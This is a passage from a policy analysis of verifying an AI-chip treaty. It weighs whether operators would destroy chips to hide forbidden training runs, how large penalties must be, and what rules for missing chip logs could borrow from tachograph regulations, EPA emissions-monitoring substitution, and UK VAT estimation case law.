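An operator that destroys half of the run's chips still faces the full penalty if inspectors find a log on any of the other half. The table assumes inspectors pick their 60 chips at random from those left in the fleet after the run.

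| Share of the run's 4,030 chips destroyed | Value lost | Chance that 60 inspections expose the run | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 90% | 60 |
| Half | $63 million | 69% | 120 |
| 90% | $113 million | 21% | 580 |
| 99% | $125 million | 2% | 5,800 |

Destroying 90% of the chips would help the operator a lot if the inspector made only 60 inspections. But the inspector would see about 3,600 chips missing beyond ordinary failures and could check more of the remaining ones. One inspector could restore the 90% chance of detection in about seven months, so the operator would have lost $113 million of chips for very little benefit.

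The operator also can't safely wait until the end of a year-long run to destroy the chips. If inspectors check five chips a month, they will have done 55 of the 60 inspections by the last month, with an 88% chance of having already caught the run. To avoid this, the operator would have to finish the run between two monthly inspections, which takes about 49,000 chips worth $1.5 billion, or destroy 4,030 chips every month, which is nearly as many over the year. More frequent inspections therefore make destruction more expensive, even if inspectors check no more chips in total.

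Hiding a run costs much less if the operator can wait until the inspector names the chips, then destroy only those with incriminating logs. Of 60 chips chosen over a year, probably only two or three would have such a log, and losing them would cost less than $100,000. That is too little to deter anyone, so deterrence would depend entirely on U.

The inspector can close most of this gap by requiring operators to report dead chips before each draw. If chips fail at 4% a year and the inspection comes two days after the draw, the chance that any of 60 chosen chips fails in between is about 1.3%. An honest operator would rarely have to explain such a failure, and a second one soon afterwards would be very hard to believe.

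### Insurance, export limits and evidence elsewhere

Insurance could reduce V, since an operator that passed off the loss as an accident might recover most of the chips' value. But insurers don't normally pay for damage that customers cause on purpose, so the operator would also have to commit fraud and persuade the insurer's investigators, who would want to know how so many chips failed at once.

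Export limits, by contrast, make chips more expensive to destroy, at least for operators in China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that traders there quote about $3 million for a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, or about $375,000 a chip. The same server costs around $550,000 in the United States, or about $69,000 a chip. Nobody has verified the listings and some sellers may be scammers, but the price has been rising for months. In the spring, Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that some NVIDIA servers had doubled in price to nearly $1 million. Older chips seem to be expensive in China too. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000* has a single quote for an H100 server that works out to about $60,000 a chip, twice the price used above.

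Renting replacements has also become harder. Since 19 November, data centres have needed US approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips. A Chinese operator that destroyed its chips might be unable to replace them at any price. This would be awkward for a treaty between the two countries, because American operators can buy new chips at the ordinary price.

Even American operators might have to wait for replacements. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring of 2026 that customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. At current rents, an operator missing 16,300 H100s would lose about $1 million a day, or $160 million over five months.

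Destroying chips is also less useful if other evidence of the run survives. Destruction then pays only if

V + U < K − R

where R is the expected penalty for the run that remains once the chips are gone. If the chips have already sent their hashes to a server that the inspector trusts, R is nearly as large as K and the operator gains almost nothing. It could still refuse to produce the matching weights, but it could do that without destroying a single chip.

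Power bills are weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, far too much to hide from a power company. But the bill would show only that the chips were running, and the operator could claim that the work was permitted.

The operator's biggest worry might be that staff will report the run. To take invented numbers, if 50 people know about it and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. In a country that punishes informants severely, the real chance could be close to zero. Destroying thousands of chips would also involve more people than training on them did.

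### How large the penalty must be

Let P be the penalty for the forbidden run and d the chance that the logs expose it, so K is d × P. Let F be the penalty for an unexplained loss and r the chance that the inspector imposes it instead of accepting an excuse, so U is r × F. The operator has no reason to prefer destruction if

F ≥ (d × P − V) / r

Suppose the penalty for the run is $2 billion (an invented figure) and the logs have a 90% chance of exposing it. The year-long run's chips are worth $126 million. If the inspector accepts half of all excuses, the penalty for an unexplained loss has to be at least

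(0.9 × $2 billion − $126 million) / 0.5 ≈ $3.3 billion

which is more than the penalty for the run itself. If the inspector accepted only one excuse in ten, $1.9 billion would be enough. The value of the chips makes little difference here, because it is small compared with the penalty. It matters more for the 90-day run at 35% of peak, whose chips are worth $1.5 billion. The penalty for losing those would need to be only about $700 million.

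Evidence from other sources would help more. Given the 64% chance that an employee talks, the operator would face about a 96% chance of exposure if it kept the chips and 64% if it destroyed them. Destroying them would then save the operator only a third of the $2 billion, and the necessary penalty for the year-long run would fall from $3.3 billion to about $1.1 billion.

All of this only stops the operator from preferring destruction to an inspection. The operator might still do the run if the model were worth enough. If it expected to gain $5 billion after paying for the computing, deterring it would require both routes to cost it more than that on average. P would have to be at least $5.6 billion and F about $9.7 billion.

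Penalties this large are dangerous for honest operators. If the inspector imposed the $3.3 billion automatically whenever the statistical alarm went off, an honest operator with a 1% false-alarm rate and four visits a year would expect to pay about $130 million a year, or about 4% of the value of its 100,000 chips. A penalty per chip would be fairer. Spread over 4,030 chips, $3.3 billion is about $830,000 each, so an honest operator that exceeded the alarm level by ten chips would owe about $8 million.

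A penalty per chip wouldn't work for chips that the inspector has already named, because the operator needs to lose only two or three of them. For those chips, the penalty would have to be close to the one for the run itself, and an honest operator would need some way to show that a failure was real. Honest failures among the named chips would be so rare that the inspector could send every failed board to a laboratory.

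Fines mean little to a government, and a rival has no easy way to collect them. A large state could accept losing even the $3.6 billion of chips in the Grok 4 example if it thought the model would give it a military advantage. Scher and colleagues rely instead on sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting the forbidden work. The rival could also resume its own training, which might be the most believable threat because it would want to do so anyway.

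Even a state that didn't care about the cost would have trouble making the loss of 46,700 chips look like ordinary failure when the inspector expects about 1,000 to fail each quarter. If it didn't care how the loss looked, it wouldn't need to destroy any chips, since it could keep them and turn the inspectors away.

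## Truck tachographs and smokestack monitors: rules written in advance for recorder gaps

Truck drivers and power plants already have to keep recorders running, and the law sets out what they must do when one stops. The European Union has regulated truck recorders since at least 1985, and the United States has had detailed rules for power-plant smokestack monitors since 1993. Both sets of rules assume that recorders will sometimes fail even when their operators are honest. If chip operators had similar rules, they would know before any chip failed what they had to do about its log and how an inspector would count it.

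### When a tachograph breaks

A tachograph is a sealed device that records a truck's speed and distance and its driver's hours of work and rest. Officials use it to check that drivers stay within their legal driving time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) sets the rules for these devices. A digital tachograph stores data in its own memory and on a smart card issued to the driver, so if one fails, much of the record should survive on the other. Keeping a second copy of a chip's log on a central server would protect it in a similar way.

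If the tachograph stops working, the driver must write down the unrecorded periods by hand, with a name or card number and a signature. The company must get the device repaired by an approved workshop "as soon as circumstances permit". If the truck can't get back to base within a week, the repair must be done on the road. National authorities can ban the truck from use if the device is not repaired as required.

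The article on breakdowns doesn't require anyone to report them to the authorities. But an officer who stops the truck can ask for all handwritten records from that day and the previous 56 days, so a driver who kept no notes during a breakdown would have a visible gap in the record.

The rules for driver cards are stricter. A driver whose card is lost, stolen or damaged has seven days to apply for a new one, and the authorities have eight working days to supply it. The driver must return a damaged card to the authorities and formally declare a lost one. In the meantime he can work without a card for up to 15 days, or longer if it takes more time to get the truck home, but only if he can prove that he couldn't produce or use the card. He also has to print the truck's own data at the start and end of each journey and sign the printouts.

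### Faults, power cuts and tampering

The regulation divides the problems that a digital tachograph detects into "events" and "faults". An event is abnormal operation that "may result from a fraud attempt", while a fault may result from "an equipment malfunction or failure". Because both definitions say "may", neither label establishes the cause. A tachograph can detect that the signal from its motion sensor has stopped, but it can't determine whether the wire corroded or somebody cut it.

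Officers treat a tachograph's record as a reason to look more closely. While a truck is moving, newer tachographs can radio officers at the roadside a short list of warning signs. These include the latest attempted security breach, the longest interruption to the power supply, sensor faults and conflicting readings of the truck's motion. The regulation forbids automatic fines based on this list. Officers may stop the truck and check it, but they must delete the data if they don't confirm any tampering.

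If a check gives officers reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, they can send the truck to a workshop for tests. The workshop looks for devices that alter the readings, and officers can keep any it finds as evidence. The regulation also bans having such a device on the truck, so officers don't have to prove the driver used it.

The rules on tachograph seals help to explain innocent damage. Normally only approved workshops and trained officers may break the seals. A mechanic who has to break one while repairing another part of the truck must leave a written statement on board with the date, time and reason, and a workshop must replace the seal within seven days. Member states must audit at least 10% of the approved workshops each year without warning, because a dishonest one could seal a rigged device.

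The most useful rule for chips may be an old one about power cuts. The regulation requires analogue tachographs with electronic sensors to mark any power interruption longer than a tenth of a second on the driver's paper record. The device can't write without power, so it has until the power returns to make the mark. An AI chip with a trustworthy clock could similarly sign a record of the gap's length at every restart. An inspector could then tell whether the chip had been off for three weeks or had lost three weeks of its log.

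A dead chip will never restart, though, so the mark would have to come from other hardware, such as a management module with its own battery.

### Paper logs and an eight-day limit in the United States

American trucks use electronic logging devices (ELDs) to record drivers' hours. The rule on malfunctions, section 395.34 of the federal trucking regulations, appears in full in J. J. Keller's *ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026). It sets firmer deadlines than the European one:

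1. The driver notes the malfunction and gives the trucking company written notice within 24 hours.
2. The driver reconstructs the records for that day and the previous seven days on paper, unless the driver already has them or can still get them from the device.
3. The driver continues on paper until the device works again, and shows the paper to any inspector who asks.
4. The company corrects the malfunction within eight days of discovering it or receiving the driver's notice, whichever comes first.

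A company that needs more time for repairs can ask the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the trucking regulator, for an extension within five days of the driver's notice. It must give each device's make, model and serial number, the date and place of the failure, and what it has done to fix it. If the request is complete, the company counts as complying until the regulator decides.

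According to FMCSA (2022) guidance on the rule, drivers and companies don't have to document a malfunction if the device still records hours accurately, but the 24-hour notice and eight-day repair requirements still apply.

The device also flags certain gaps itself. It reports a power malfunction if it had no power during 30 minutes or more of driving in a 24-hour period. According to FMCSA, it flags more than 30 minutes of driving in 24 hours by someone it can't identify. A driver who unplugs the device or doesn't log in therefore triggers a flag, but an honest driver's loose cable would cause the same power malfunction as unplugging it.

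The rules alone don't show how often officers catch tampering, and the European regulation leaves penalties to the member states.

### What a chip operator could take from the truck rules

A reporting deadline would be easy to copy. If operators had to report each dead chip's serial number and location within 24 hours, the inspector would always have an up-to-date list of dead chips before choosing which ones to check.

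The handwritten record that replaces a broken tachograph is harder to copy for AI chips. A truck driver knows roughly when he drove yesterday, and an officer can compare his account with fuel receipts or toll records. An operator could likewise write down which job a dead chip had been running, but it could use that statement to hide what the chip did. The statement would be more useful if other chips had worked on the same job and survived, because their logs should match it. If every chip on the job had died, the statement would be worth very little.

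The time limits are harder to apply to chips. A company can fix a tachograph in a week, after which the truck's record resumes, but the gap left by a permanently failed chip ends only when somebody confirms that the chip is dead. The truck rules also don't specify how to count driving time if the driver's notes are missing or unbelievable. An inspector with a box of unreadable chips would face the same problem. The rules for power plants do cover that kind of case.

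### How Part 75 fills a gap

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs emissions markets in which a power plant must surrender an allowance for each ton of pollution it reports. One of them, the Acid Rain Program, covers sulphur dioxide (SO2), which instruments in the smokestack measure continuously. If an unmeasured hour counted as zero, a broken monitor would save the plant money, so the Part 75 regulations require the plant to fill every gap with an estimate.

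The steps for SO2 are in *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. They depend on how long the gap is and on the monitor's availability, the percentage of the plant's recent operating hours for which the monitor has valid data.

In an invented example, a coal-fired unit emits two tons of SO2 an hour at a concentration of 410 parts per million (ppm). Its SO2 monitor fails for 60 hours, during which the unit emits 120 tons, but its gas flow monitor keeps working. The SO2 readings were 400 ppm in the hour before the gap and 420 ppm in the hour after. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile (the level that 90% of readings didn't exceed) was 520 ppm, the 95th percentile was 560 ppm and the highest reading was 700 ppm. The unit could produce at most 1,500 ppm.

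| Monitor availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Tons counted for the 60-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 152 |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 164 |
| 80% to under 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same | 205 |
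| Under 80% | Highest possible concentration | The same | 439 |

In the first two rows, the substitute value for a longer gap is the average of the hours before and after it, if that is higher than the percentile. For the same 60 missing hours, a plant with a good monitor needs 32 more allowances than if the monitor had worked, and a plant with a very unreliable one needs 319 more.

The estimated total jumps when a gap passes 24 hours, because the higher estimate then applies to the whole gap. With a good monitor, a 24-hour gap counts as 48 tons and a 25-hour gap as about 63. If a technician gets the monitor working just before the 25th hour, that hour counts at its measured two tons, and the plant saves about 13 allowances.

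Availability covers the last 8,760 hours in which the plant operated, which is a full year for a plant that never stops. The plant has to recalculate it for every hour of a gap, according to the eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. So even a monitor with a perfect record becomes expensive if it stays broken. In a plant that runs nonstop:

- after 438 missing hours, or about 18 days, availability falls below 95%;
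- after 876 hours, or about 37 days, it falls below 90%;
- after 1,752 hours, or 73 days, it falls below 80%, and every further hour counts at the highest possible concentration.

Old failures eventually drop out of the calculation, so a plant with a bad year behind it can return to the milder estimates.

The rules for nitrogen oxides and gas flow use the same percentages but draw on the previous 2,160 valid hours at a similar level of output, and plants fill short gaps with the average from those hours. A plant that can show its pollution controls were working properly may use lower values in the two harshest rows. Under the eCFR, plants also don't need estimates for hours that a certified backup monitor recorded.

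Software at the plant calculates all of this, so no official has to judge why the monitor failed. Part 75 thus differs from UK value-added tax assessments, where an official estimates the missing amounts case by case.

### Whether the rule kept monitors running

Monitors have become more reliable since the programme began. In the second quarter of 1996, median availability was 98% and the average was 96%, according to *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997). Plants used estimates for just under 3% of hourly records. By 2020, median availability was between 99.6% and 99.9% for the four main measurements (EPA, 2021). EPA's *Monitoring Insights*, a list of the agency's short analyses, includes no later study of availability.

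A second analysis, by EPA (2021), covers 181 million hours of data from 2015 to 2019. Plants had to estimate about 1.1 million of those hours, or 0.6%. The EPA considers about 42% of those estimates highly likely to be too high. Plants therefore use the rule's harsher estimates regularly, but for only about one hour in 400.

The EPA argues that plants have an incentive to keep their monitors working because they don't want to report more pollution than they emit. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006) also includes incentives and automatic penalties among the programme's basic elements. The improvement fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Monitors may have got better over the 24 years, and plant staff have had more practice with them. Part 75 also requires regular quality tests, which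 would have caught bad instruments even without a penalty. Measuring how much the estimates contributed would require a comparison with similar plants that had to monitor their emissions but could fill gaps with a neutral average.

Nobody knew at first whether the availability percentages that trigger each estimate were right. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1998) explains that a 1995 settlement of lawsuits, one of them brought by the Environmental Defense Fund, required the agency to check them using data from 1993 to 1996. A chip treaty would need a similar review, because its first percentages would also be guesses.

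### Counting missing logs as chip-days

The simplest version for chips would skip the milder steps and assume that every chip with a missing log was working at full speed. If 500 logs are missing and each should have covered 45 days on average, they count as

500 × 45 = 22,500 chip-days

At 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day, that is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator would have to count that computing as done, even if all 500 chips had been idle. That much computing would be enough for nearly two forbidden runs under the draft treaty, whose upper limit is 10^24 FLOP.

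At a more realistic 35% of peak speed, the same chip-days come to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit. But under the full-speed estimate, losing a log can never reduce the operator's total. A chip can't exceed its maximum speed, so a secret run on those 500 chips would be counted as using at least as much computing as it really did. The inspector then doesn't need to know whether the chips failed or the operator destroyed them, at least if the rules limit total computing. Under the 35% estimate, an operator that could run its chips faster than that would gain by losing the logs.

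The average of 45 days of lost log per chip assumes that chips die evenly through a 90-day period and that the operator reports their dates of death truthfully. An operator could report that a chip died on day 10 and then run it for another 80 days. To allow for this, the inspector would have to count every day until someone examined the dead board. If that happened only at the end of the period, the 500 logs would count as 45,000 chip-days, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This rule would give operators a reason to have dead boards examined quickly, which inspectors would want too.

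An honest operator could easily exceed the draft treaty's limit under this rule. The operator in the worked example has 100,000 chips and loses about 1,000 in 90 days. If nobody can read the dead chips, the missing logs count as 45,000 chip-days each quarter, nearly four times the limit, even if the operator reports the dates honestly. If a laboratory can read nine in ten, the total is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, under half the limit. Either total would be small compared with the threshold in a ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP.

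### Why the power-plant percentages won't work for chips

Copying the milder steps from Part 75 would cause two problems. First, 95% availability is far too low a bar for a large fleet. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips should produce logs for 9 million chip-days. An operator could lose 5% of them, covering 450,000 chip-days or about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and still get the mildest treatment. The honest operator's 45,000 chip-days are 0.5% of the total, so the first cutoff would probably have to be nearer 99%. Even a 99% cutoff would leave enough chip-days unlogged for several runs at the draft treaty's limit.

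The second problem is how to estimate what a chip was doing during a gap. For a power plant, averaging the hours before and after makes sense, because a plant that burned coal at noon and at two o'clock was almost certainly burning coal at one. A chip can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in minutes, so an operator that knew the inspector would use the average could run ordinary jobs before and after the secret one. A power plant's operator could cheat in the same way, for example by burning dirtier coal while the monitor is off, but one day of extra pollution adds little to a year's emissions. A short gap in a chip's logs would be similarly harmless only if the missing chip-days were too few for a forbidden run.

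The SO2 rules limit total emissions, so it doesn't matter which hours the tons came from. An annual computing budget also limits a total, so it makes sense to add up all the missing chip-days. Under a ban on large training runs, location matters too, because the 22,500 chip-days might come from 500 chips in ten cities, which would have had great trouble training one model together. To enforce such a ban, the inspector could add up only the missing chip-days from chips that shared a fast network, and treat scattered losses more leniently.

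### Bad luck, and charges without blame

A rule like this can punish people who have done nothing wrong. If lightning destroys a monitor, the plant may have to surrender allowances for SO2 that it never emitted. A chip operator could also lose logs through no fault of its own. At the peak of the Titan supercomputer's failures, Oak Ridge was losing 12 GPUs a day because of a corroding resistor. If that had continued for 90 days and nobody could read the dead GPUs, about 2.9% of the machine's logs would have been missing. That would pass Part 75's 95% cutoff but fail one set at 99%.

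Defenders of the rule can answer that the plant isn't being punished, because nobody has found it guilty of anything. The market needs a number for every hour, even the hours nobody measured. *Emission monitoring, reporting, and verification (MRV) for U.S. cap and trade programs* (Schreifels, 2012) gives completeness as the purpose of substitute data and fairness as a reason for a complete record, since each source has to pay for every ton it reports. It makes sense for the operator to bear the risk that the estimate is wrong, because the operator can buy a backup monitor or keep spare parts, and knows the price of a gap in advance. If inspectors had to prove concealment before counting a missing log against an operator, most concealment would go unpenalized, because a burnt chip rarely shows what it was computing.

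This answer is fairly convincing for power plants, where the result is a bill. It is weaker for chips if the estimate can put an operator over a legal limit. A government "counted as" having trained a forbidden model would face sanctions, and its rivals would treat that as a finding of guilt whatever the treaty called it. A substitution rule is easier to defend if the estimate is deducted from a computing budget, or if a large total leads to more inspections, as a tachograph's warning signs lead to a roadside check.

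The price also has to be high enough to deter concealment, which could be hard on honest operators. In the earlier example of a year-long run with a $2 billion penalty, an operator would have no reason to prefer destroying the 4,030 chips if losing them was certain to cost about $1.7 billion, or about $415,000 per chip. At that rate, an honest operator that lost 1,000 chips a quarter, all unreadable, would owe $415 million each quarter, or about 13% of its fleet's value. If a laboratory could read nine in ten of those chips, the operator would owe about $42 million, which is still a lot to pay every quarter. Charging only for losses above the baseline would spare honest operators most of this, but it would reopen the dispute over what the baseline should be.

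Power plants have an easier time partly because their monitors work more than 99% of the time and the estimates are usually only somewhat higher than actual emissions. Plants can also petition for exceptions, which Schakenbach and colleagues list among the programme's basic elements, along with more flexible rules for plants with low emissions. A chip regime could use both, allowing petitions for fires and bad batches and setting simpler rules for operators with too few chips to matter.

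The allowance for working pollution controls might be the best part to copy. A plant that lost its monitor but can prove its controls were running gets a lower emissions estimate. A chip operator could earn the same treatment by using an independent power meter to show that a rack was idle, or by showing that the surviving chips on the same job logged permitted work. Accidental gaps would then do the most harm to operators with no other evidence, and those operators could arrange to collect some before anything broke.

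## UK value-added tax assessments when business records are missing

British businesses add value-added tax (VAT) to most of their prices and pass it on to the government. A shop without sales records could hide how much it owes, so the law lets the tax authority estimate the amount. The American power-plant rules set a fixed formula for estimating missing amounts, but a VAT officer has to find a method that suits the business, using whatever evidence is left.

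Under section 73 of the Value Added Tax Act 1994, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) may assess the tax due "to the best of their judgment" if a trader hasn't filed returns, hasn't kept the documents needed to check them, or has filed returns that appear incomplete or incorrect. The trader owes the assessed amount unless HMRC withdraws the assessment or an appeal reduces it. HMRC doesn't have to show why the records are missing.

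Subsection 7 of section 73, which covers missing goods, would also suit chips. If a trader can't account for goods it obtained, HMRC may tax the trader as if it had sold them, unless the trader proves, for example, that it still has them or that they "have been lost or destroyed". The draft AI treaty similarly counts a chip as working until someone certifies its destruction, but it has no equivalent provision for lost chips.

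Subsection 8 deals with traders who would rather pay an estimated bill than file a return. If a trader pays an estimated bill, never files the proper return and then misses another return, HMRC may set the next estimate higher than it otherwise would. An operator that benefited from the estimates used in place of its missing logs would likewise have a reason to keep losing them.

### What "best judgment" requires

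The leading explanation is Mr Justice Woolf's December 1980 judgment in *Van Boeckel*, a case about a pub. The Court of Appeal's *Rahman v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (2002) quotes it at length. Woolf set three requirements:

- Officers must act honestly. They can't pick a figure they believe is higher than the tax could possibly be and leave the trader to get it reduced on appeal.
- They must have some material to base the figure on.
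- They must consider that material fairly and reach a reasonable figure.

Tax officers don't have to investigate exhaustively, because the trader must file the return and usually has the information. In *Van Boeckel*, officers studied five weeks of a pub's trading and applied the results to the whole period, which Woolf accepted. The tribunal had reduced the bill to allow for theft from the pub, but Woolf held that this didn't make the original estimate invalid.

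A tax officer must consider the evidence fairly, so an officer with booking sheets showing a half-empty restaurant couldn't assume it was full every night. The same duty would limit the simplest rule for chips, which counts every missing log as full-speed computing.

### Estimating a restaurant's sales

The *Rahman* case concerned the Khayam, an Indian restaurant in Evesham. Two officers visited in November 1994, when the owner was about to sell it, and had only a few hours to devise a check on its VAT returns. They worked from the restaurant's drinks:

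1. They took a year's invoices for wine, beer and spirits and added the restaurant's usual mark-ups, which were 100% to 117%. This gave the drinks sales.
2. They went through six weeks of meal bills and found that drinks made up about 14% of what customers spent.
3. They divided the drinks sales by 0.14 to get total sales, and worked out the VAT.
4. They compared this with the VAT the owner had declared and assumed he had under-declared by the same proportion in three earlier quarters.

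The officers had counted some drinks purchases twice because they added up both invoices and delivery notes. The second column shows the effect of correcting their figures.

| | Officers' estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks sales in the year | £23,410 | £18,855 |
| Total sales in the year | £167,214 | £134,678 |
| VAT due | £29,428 | £23,734 |
| VAT declared | £19,531 | £19,531 |
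| Shortfall for the year | £9,897 | £4,203 |
| Shortfall for all seven quarters | £17,249 | £7,316 |

Errors of about £2,600 in the drinks purchases had more than doubled the estimated shortfall. The assumption that drinks made up 14% of sales mattered just as much, because at 17% the corrected shortfall for the year would have been only about £44. The owner argued for a higher percentage, but the tribunal found that he hadn't shown 14% to be unrealistic, so he still owed £7,316.

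The trader also argued that an estimate more than twice too high couldn't be anyone's best judgment. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It asked whether the mistake was consistent with "an honest and genuine attempt" to make a reasoned assessment, and found that double counting in a hurry was consistent with one. It also advised tribunals to spend less time on the officers' conduct and more on how much tax was owed.

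### How a trader can displace the estimate

Recent First-tier Tribunal decisions differ on who has the burden of proof when the officers' judgment is challenged. *Parvaiz Akhtar v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) puts it on HMRC, while *B J Shere Khan Star City Limited & Anor v The Commissioners* (2025) puts it on the trader. The difference rarely changes the result, because honest officers with some evidence nearly always pass the test. Both decisions require the trader to prove that the assessed amount is wrong.

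Akhtar ran an off-licence and kept no till rolls. His accountant had worked out sales by adding a mark-up to purchases. HMRC took the most complete month of till readings, September 2022, filled its gaps with 15 undated readings, and applied the resulting uplift to more than three years of returns. The till had also opened without recording a sale more than 25 times a day on average. The explanation given was that staff were putting in money from lottery cards and giving change to people waiting for a bus. But the accountant's analysis counted 1,396 lottery transactions and 529 unexplained openings, and these transactions alone would have opened the till far more than 529 times. The tribunal upheld the full £29,199.

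A tribunal rejected HMRC's estimate of hidden sales at the Shere Khan restaurant in Birmingham for 2011 to 2014. HMRC had based the estimate on till data from autumn 2017, when new owners ran the restaurant and had changed the menu. The data combined two restaurants, and a 17-day sample used for cash sales included the festival of Eid. HMRC didn't produce the data at the hearing.

The same restaurant lost on a different point because of its own missing records. It claimed that 12% of its sales were VAT-free cold food, but staff had thrown away the receipts. HMRC allowed 1–2%. The tribunal thought this was "quite likely too low" but left it in place because the restaurant couldn't prove a higher figure. A chip operator with no other evidence might also have to accept an estimate that the judges doubted.

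### Penalties need separate proof

HMRC can assess a trader for lost tax without alleging dishonesty, as it did in Akhtar's case. Penalties are charged in addition to the tax, and HMRC has to prove the conduct that justifies them. The Upper Tribunal's *New Claire Wine Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) gives the standard rates as 30% of the lost tax for a careless error, 70% for a deliberate one and 100% for a deliberate one that the trader also took steps to conceal.

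HMRC normally has four years to assess VAT, or 20 if the trader caused the loss deliberately. The tribunal found that Shere Khan's errors were careless rather than deliberate, so HMRC's assessments were too late for every period except the last.

The estimate can still determine the size of the penalty. *The Commissioners for HMRC v Sintra Global, Inc & Anor* (2025) was a Court of Appeal case about alleged alcohol smuggling. Two lower tribunals had ruled that HMRC must prove the underlying tax before it can collect a penalty based on it. Sir Launcelot Henderson, who gave the lead judgment, concluded that HMRC must prove the dishonesty, but the taxpayer must still disprove the tax. The court allowed HMRC's appeal and sent the cases back for rehearing, according to RPC's *Court of Appeal considers burden of proof in penalty appeals*.

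The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that *New Claire Wine* also made it easier for HMRC to show that an error was deliberate, because HMRC no longer has to allege or prove dishonesty. The company had bought and sold 9,700 cases of wine that weren't in its records.

If a chip treaty copied this arrangement, an operator could face a penalty calculated from computing that nobody had shown took place. As with the power-plant formula, it would be safer to count the estimate only against a computing budget, and to make the inspector prove that a forbidden run took place and how large it was before imposing sanctions.

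### The American limit on unsupported estimates

American tax law also presumes that the authority's figure is correct, but only after the authority has shown some connection between the taxpayer and the income. The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's *Weimerskirch v. Commissioner* (1979). Weimerskirch had reported income of $5,762 for 1972. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calculated that he had made $30,000 by selling 70 quarter-spoons of heroin a week for 25 weeks, at a profit of $1,200 a week.

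The arithmetic was detailed, but the IRS called no witnesses and offered no evidence that Weimerskirch had ever sold heroin. It had two confidential informers but wouldn't name them. The court held that evidence the IRS kept secret couldn't support the tax bill, and reversed the decision against him. It contrasted his case with one where the presumption did apply, that of a woman who had been convicted over heroin sales and had sold to a federal agent.

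Bad record-keeping doesn't remove this requirement (*Walker v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Third Circuit). Once there is some linking evidence, the burden moves to the taxpayer (*Kenneth M. Baker v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*).

A chip operator falls somewhere between the two kinds of taxpayer. Everyone knows that it runs chips, just as everyone knew that the Khayam sold food, so it seems fair to estimate how much computing its missing logs covered. Whether any of that computing was forbidden training is closer to the heroin question, and an inspector would need more evidence than a missing log, such as heavy network traffic from chips that the operator had reported dead. As with the informers, a state that accused its rival on the basis of secret intelligence would have to reveal some of it or find other evidence.

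### Secondary records for chips

At a data centre, an inspector could use several other records in place of drinks invoices and meal bills. These records differ mainly in who holds them and how much they reveal.

| Record | Who holds a copy | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered electricity | Power company | The most work the site could have done | Doesn't show what the work was |
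| Cooling load | Operator | Heat from chips, including any running on unmetered power | Operator's own sensors |
| Network traffic | Operator; the internet provider for outside links | Chips exchanging results, as they do in training | Little of it leaves the building |
| Job-scheduler records | Operator | Which job ran on which servers, and when | Easy to edit |
| Cloud invoices | Operator and customer | Chip-hours rented out | None exist for the operator's own work |

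The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers, keeps the most useful record, but that record is also the least trustworthy. Its entries are more credible if they match a customer's invoice or logs from surviving chips that ran the same job.

Cooling is a useful check on the electricity meter because nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat. In a water-cooled hall, the heat in kilowatts is about 4.2 times the water flow in litres per second times its temperature rise in degrees Celsius. If the water flows at 12 litres a second and warms by 10 degrees, the chips are giving off about 500 kilowatts. If the power company supplied much less than that, the site has another source of power.

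### What an electricity bill can rule out

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. After 90 days, 9,500 have complete logs, which show them busy 60% of the time and idle the rest. The other 500 have no logs, and the operator says a power surge destroyed those chips on day 20. According to Epoch AI, a busy chip uses 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling. We assume an idle one uses 0.4 kilowatts.

1. The logged chips average 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.94 kilowatts. Over 2,160 hours, 9,500 of them use about 19,290 megawatt-hours (MWh).
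2. The power company's meter shows 19,600 MWh, which leaves about 310 MWh for the 500 chips.
3. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that is enough for about 240,000 chip-hours, or 10,000 chip-days. This assumes the chips were switched off whenever they weren't working, which leaves the most electricity for work.
4. At 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day, the 500 chips did at most about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Without the meter, the inspector would have to allow for 45,000 chip-days, or 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure also matches the operator's account that 500 chips ran for 20 days, which is 10,000 chip-days. That much computation is just under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run.

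The result depends on subtracting one large number from another. If the estimate for the logged chips is 3% too high, because the weather was cool or the idle chips used less than assumed, the missing chips could have used another 580 MWh. The bound then rises to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for two forbidden runs. A meter serving only the 500 chips and their cooling would avoid this problem. With the same 3% error, the bound would be about 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP, still under the limit.

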